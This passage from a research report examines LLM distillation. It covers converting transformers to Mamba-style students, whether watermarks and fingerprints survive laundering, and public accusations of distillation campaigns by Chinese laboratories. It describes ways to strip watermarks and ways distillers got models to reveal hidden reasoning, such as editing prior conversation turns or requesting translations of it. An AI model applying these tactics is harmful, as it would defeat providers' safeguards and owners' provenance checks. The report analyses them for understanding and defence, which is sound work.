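Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, measured how much the copied attention matrices help. They replaced half of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter chat model and kept its MLP layers. The student scored 48% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the new layers started from the old matrices. It scored 26%, about the same as guessing, when they started from random values and received the same training.

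Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, found a smaller penalty. Their students were consistently worse without the copied attention matrices, but still reasonably good. This may be because they first trained the new layers to match the teacher's internal outputs, which could partly make up for starting without its attention weights. Wang and colleagues used only the teacher's text and probabilities.

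Early conversions did badly on long texts and step-by-step reasoning. The new layers compress all the preceding text, so a small error early in an answer affects everything after it. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* by having the student generate its own answers while the teacher supplied its probabilities at every position. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers and copied everything else. Their students matched the teachers at finding a fact in a long text and kept 83% to 93% of the teachers' average score in mathematics. The best of six earlier methods kept 68% and 66%.

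These are the costs and losses of four conversions. Wang and colleagues kept half of the attention layers in the version shown, and Raje and colleagues kept a quarter:

| Conversion | Original model | Training tokens | Benchmark | Original's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Phi-1.5, 1.3B | 3 billion | average of six | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 20 billion | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.00 | 7.35 |
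| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.7 billion | MMLU | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| Raje and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 3 billion | MATH-500 | 96.4% | 92% |

With more training, the loss can disappear. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this still meant up to 150 billion tokens. The larger student scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the original on reasoning benchmarks. The original transformer improved about as much when given the same training, so most of the gain came from the additional training data.

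The number of tokens needed for distillation is also falling. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) reports that copying the attention matrices leaves the new layers with badly adjusted memory and gates. Setting these from the teacher's behaviour before the main distillation cut the tokens needed for the same quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

### Copied layers can carry a weight mark

All these conversions copy the teacher's MLP layers into the student, along with any watermark the owner put in those weights. The layers keep their shape, so the owner can still apply the watermark key to them.

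Whether the mark remains readable depends on how much training changes those layers. Bick and colleagues found that the MLP layers can stay frozen with little loss of quality, which would leave the mark intact. Goldstein and colleagues got much worse results with frozen layers, so they trained the layers at a low learning rate to preserve the teacher's knowledge. That resembles fine-tuning, and Uchida and colleagues could still read every bit of their mark after fine-tuning.

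Whether a secret trigger would survive is harder to predict. The new layers would have to detect a key of several tokens before the copied layers could respond to it. But the student starts with many of the marked weights and trains on the marked model's answers, and that combination usually preserved most of the trigger answers in the image classifiers of Bansal and colleagues.

No one appears to have published a test in which an owner watermarks a transformer, someone converts it to another architecture, and the owner looks for the mark. The closest evidence concerns natural fingerprints in models that kept their attention layers. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared a Qwen model with a version that its developers had converted to a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLP layers. The statistics of the attention weights still matched.

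*FNF* (2026) tested its fingerprint on models that reuse weights in a changed structure, such as Solar, which extends Mistral's 32 layers to 48. These models scored much higher than models from unrelated families. *FNF* also points out that most fingerprinting methods assume an unchanged structure. Converting a model to a new structure could therefore defeat those methods even if the student keeps many of the original weights.

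*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) shows the contrast with ordinary distillation most clearly. Its test, which uses only the weights, perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from both independent and distilled models. But the test requires two models with compatible structures, so it couldn't be applied unchanged to a transformer and its Mamba version.

To avoid copied marks, a launderer would have to start the student without the teacher's layers, and it would then probably need much more training. A Mamba-2 model about the size of Bick and colleagues' student was trained from random weights on 315 billion tokens, more than 100 times the student's 3 billion, and still averaged three points lower. That model had no teacher, so a student that started from random weights with one might need fewer tokens, but there is little reason to expect 3 billion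 to be enough.

A student that starts from somebody else's public model can avoid the watermarks with less data and training time than one that starts from random weights. When Lukas and colleagues started their image-classifying students from a network trained on other pictures, a successful attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 5,000 pictures instead of 20,000. On ImageNet, the attack took roughly a quarter of the time needed to train a model from scratch. These students lost almost all the watermarks, including the entangled one, which had survived in students with the same architecture that started from random weights. A language-model thief gains less from this method if the owner built the teacher on the same public model, because the student then shares the teacher's starting point.

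### What the tokens would cost through an API

Goldstein and colleagues put the cost of converting their 72-billion-parameter model at less than $2,000. It took about 68 hours on eight processors. They trained with the teacher for the first 600 million tokens, then on ordinary text without it for the last 100 million.

Suppose an API charges $10 for every million tokens it writes. This is a round figure for illustration and not a particular provider's price. If prompts cost nothing and the average answer has 500 tokens, the same volume would require

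600 million / 500 = 1.2 million answers

600 × $10 = $6,000

The API bill alone would be at least three times the $2,000 cost of the whole conversion. The two would be equal at about $3.33 per million tokens, and at $1 per million the API text would cost only $600. The API bill doesn't include training the student, and the $2,000 doesn't include stealing the weights.

The $6,000 would also buy much less information. In the conversion, the teacher processes existing web text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. An API that returns only text provides one chosen token at a time and nothing about the internal layers. The method of Raje and colleagues would be impossible through such an API at any price, since the teacher has to assess text the student has written.

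Most API distillers don't need that much text, however, because they can start from a capable public model and teach it particular skills. At the same average length, the 200,000 answers that Pan and colleagues used would come to 100 million tokens and cost $1,000. That price is a weak deterrent, and the provider's best protection is probably its record of the 200,000 requests, which it wouldn't have if the distiller ran stolen weights.

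### Which extraction results apply to laundering

When a mark disappears in an extraction experiment, a launderer can expect the same result, because anyone with the weights can generate the same answers privately and train the same student. The fresh students that lost random trigger sets or weight marks are therefore good evidence about laundering too.

A watermark's survival in ordinary distillation is weaker evidence that it would survive a launderer who holds the teacher's weights. If that launderer distilled a model marked with T2S in the usual way, the new model should carry the mark too, but the launderer could also use methods that need the weights, such as Hong and colleagues' filter against backdoors.

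Training on full probabilities makes the launderer's student a better copy, but the student often carries more of the watermark than it would if trained on hard labels. A launderer can reduce this risk by training on the top answers alone, though the student's quality will drop somewhat.

Extraction results for *DAWN* and for text watermarks added during sampling don't apply to laundering, where the distiller holds the weights. The owner also can't use radioactivity tests for these watermarks, because the student never trained on marked text.

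Fine-tuning experiments are probably a better guide to a converted model than extraction experiments, because much of the student begins as a copy of the teacher. If the student's maker publishes its weights, the teacher's owner can look for a mark directly in the copied layers. If the student is available only through an API, the owner has to rely on trigger answers and natural fingerprints, and no one has yet measured how well either survives conversion.

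## Reports of distillation from deployed models

The most detailed public accusations of distillation are based on server records. A provider can see which accounts query its model, how they pay and what they ask, so it may identify a distiller without testing the student. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published two long reports of this kind. It does not mention in either report that it tested a finished student, for a watermark or in any other way.

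### Three laboratories in February

In its first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers.

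| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | over 3.4 million | request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

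Anthropic also used IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. A single prompt rarely revealed a distiller. A request for careful data analysis, for example, looks harmless until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

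Anthropic mentions "behavioral fingerprinting" among its defences, but this means recognising distillers by their traffic, not by fingerprints in a student model. The company published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how well the metadata supports them.

In some of its queries, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A student trained on such grades learns which answers Claude scores highly without training on Claude's prose. A text watermark would therefore have little chance of reaching the student, even though the developer had used Claude as a teacher.

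### Seven laboratories in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
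| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | not given | not given |

The total is about 190 million, more than 11 times the February figure, and Alibaba accounts for nearly four fifths of it. The counts cover different periods, so they understate DeepSeek's activity relative to Moonshot's. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot about 250,000 if its count covers all three months.

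Most of these laboratories wanted Claude's reasoning traces. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. For some models, Anthropic's API withholds the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which later requests can use. Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn these references back into the full text of the reasoning.

As in February, Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", based mainly on account metadata and irregular traffic. It says Alibaba's first pool contained nearly 5,000 false accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's network doesn't by itself identify the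 company behind a query.

SenseTime left more direct evidence, since it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. Where Alibaba has published the weights of successive versions, Anthropic could use the comparison developed by Rawat and colleagues to check whether the newer ones predict Claude's reasoning unusually well, but it doesn't report doing so.

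### When the suspect's answers come from the teacher

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes sent their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fake accounts, and it kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

This creates a problem for every test that queries a suspect model. An owner who sent test questions to such a service might find the teacher's watermark, phrasing or name in the answers because the teacher had written them. That would be evidence of misuse, but it wouldn't show that a student had inherited anything from the teacher. If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can avoid the problem by downloading the model and running it directly.

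Server records have a different weakness, which is that they may not lead to the laboratory that trained on the conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the provider's logs lead to a reseller's customers and not to SenseTime. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct querying.

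A text watermark could help here, because marked text stays marked when someone sells it. A student trained on enough of that text might show radioactivity even if its developer never held an account with the provider. But the provider would have to mark everyone's answers, because marking only those sent to suspicious accounts would leave unmarked the conversations that ordinary-looking services resell.

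### The US government's accusations

In April 2026, the White House alleged in a memo that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in the memo of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International.

In September, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), CISA (the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development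 strategy.

The agencies go further than Anthropic in linking particular teachers to particular students. They state, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o. Their entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills involved, but cite no accounts, payments, traffic records, watermarks or tests of the students that would support the links. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, but readers can't check these links from the published entries.

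The dates in at least one entry also conflict. The agencies place DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on those models' outputs, but not within the stated period. The error may be minor, but it is a reason not to treat the list as a precise record of which teachers were used for each model.

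The agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less from them. This is similar to the watermarking in *DAWN*, which changes a few answers to leave a recognisable trace in the student. A company could try to do both. However, the agencies warn that distillers check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures, and these checks could also detect a watermark that lowers quality.

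OpenAI has made similar accusations. Just Security reports that it told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories. On September 30, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators had been trying since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. They did this by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI calls this activity "consistent with" distillation. Queries can show that someone collected reasoning, but not what they trained on it.

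### Replies and the question of how much it mattered

When TechInformed covered the February accusation, none of the three accused laboratories had replied, publicly or to journalists. After the September disclosures, Martindale reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. That warning did not respond to the evidence about accounts and traffic.

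A different objection accepts that the queries took place but doubts their importance. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February disclosure, the newsletter's author argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, the estimate is 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or roughly

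16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

That would be a substantial collection. The author had worked on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at a comparable stage. But the number of tokens is a crude measure of how much the student benefits. Answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's skill, requires the student to generate its own attempts, which a teacher can't supply.

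The September figures weaken the first part of this argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total. The second part still holds, partly because many exchanges didn't produce text for a student model to imitate. Zhipu, for instance, made more than 3 million exchanges over ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* likewise points out that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

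To measure how much the harvested data contributed to one model, a laboratory would have to train the model twice, with and without that data. Only the accused companies could do this with their own training methods. A watermark wouldn't measure the contribution either. A strong trace shows that the student learned from marked text, but a student can pick up word preferences without gaining much skill. Pan and colleagues showed that it can also keep the skill while losing most of the trace.

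### Anthropic's defences in October

Anthropic has run a controlled experiment of this kind on its own models. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, so students can do well with summaries alone. Without the student's score before training, one can't tell what share of its improvement the 8.6-point difference represents.

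The experiment explains why Anthropic now concentrates on protecting the reasoning. 许 describes three layers of defence:

- Anthropic restricts what customers can do with the reasoning. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can no longer edit the conversation that precedes it, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal it. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them, for example when a user asks Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Their false-positive rate is below 0.1%.
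- Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for requests that the classifiers block.

The first restriction also affects honest developers, some of whom have to change their software. According to an Anthropic help page, it applies only to new API accounts on most of the models it covers, but to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It says turning away distillers has cost it meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens.

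In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports "early evidence" that these methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure covers reasoning tokens, so distillers may still collect many final answers.

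The wide range suggests the estimate is rough, and a company can count only the extraction it detects. A distiller who found a method the classifiers miss would lower the measured total while taking as much as before. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillers can move to a less protected model, as Zhipu had already done when it gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a July article on Alibaba's campaign, Uren (2026) was already pessimistic about stopping distillation as a whole.

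These defences may also make distillation harder to detect later. The test by Rawat and colleagues needed the teacher's reasoning traces to recognise students of DeepSeek-R1. A provider that hides its reasoning gives students less to learn from, but it also has less of its own distinctive text to look for in a suspected student's output.

### Stolen or borrowed weights

All the campaigns Anthropic describes are extraction. Allegations about disguised weights depend on different evidence. Someone who already has a model's file sends the owner no queries, so the accuser has to compare the two models.

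*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, published in July 2025 by an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI, alleged that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model by converting and retraining Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, although Huawei claimed to have trained it from scratch. HonestAGI calculated how widely the attention weights vary within each layer of both models, then compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two models was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

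Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the allegation. The lab said it had not based the model on further training of another manufacturer's model and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used, Reuters reported that month.

The correlation is inconclusive because it compares only one number per layer, and two models built and trained in similar ways could show the same rise and fall with depth. Judging whether 0.927 is unusual would require the same calculation for many independently trained models of similar design. Comparing individual hidden units, as Zhu and colleagues did, would give stronger evidence, but their method would first have to be adapted to the changed architecture.

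HonestAGI alleged that Huawei kept Qwen's weights and continued training them. Even if true, this would not be laundering by distillation, because a newly initialized student would have had none of Qwen's weights. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to use and modify, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had truthfully described its model's origin, not about theft.

Neither the Pangu dispute nor Anthropic's disclosures confirm that anyone has distilled a stolen model into a new one to remove its identifying marks. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about how often this happens, because someone who succeeded would leave no server records or matching weights.
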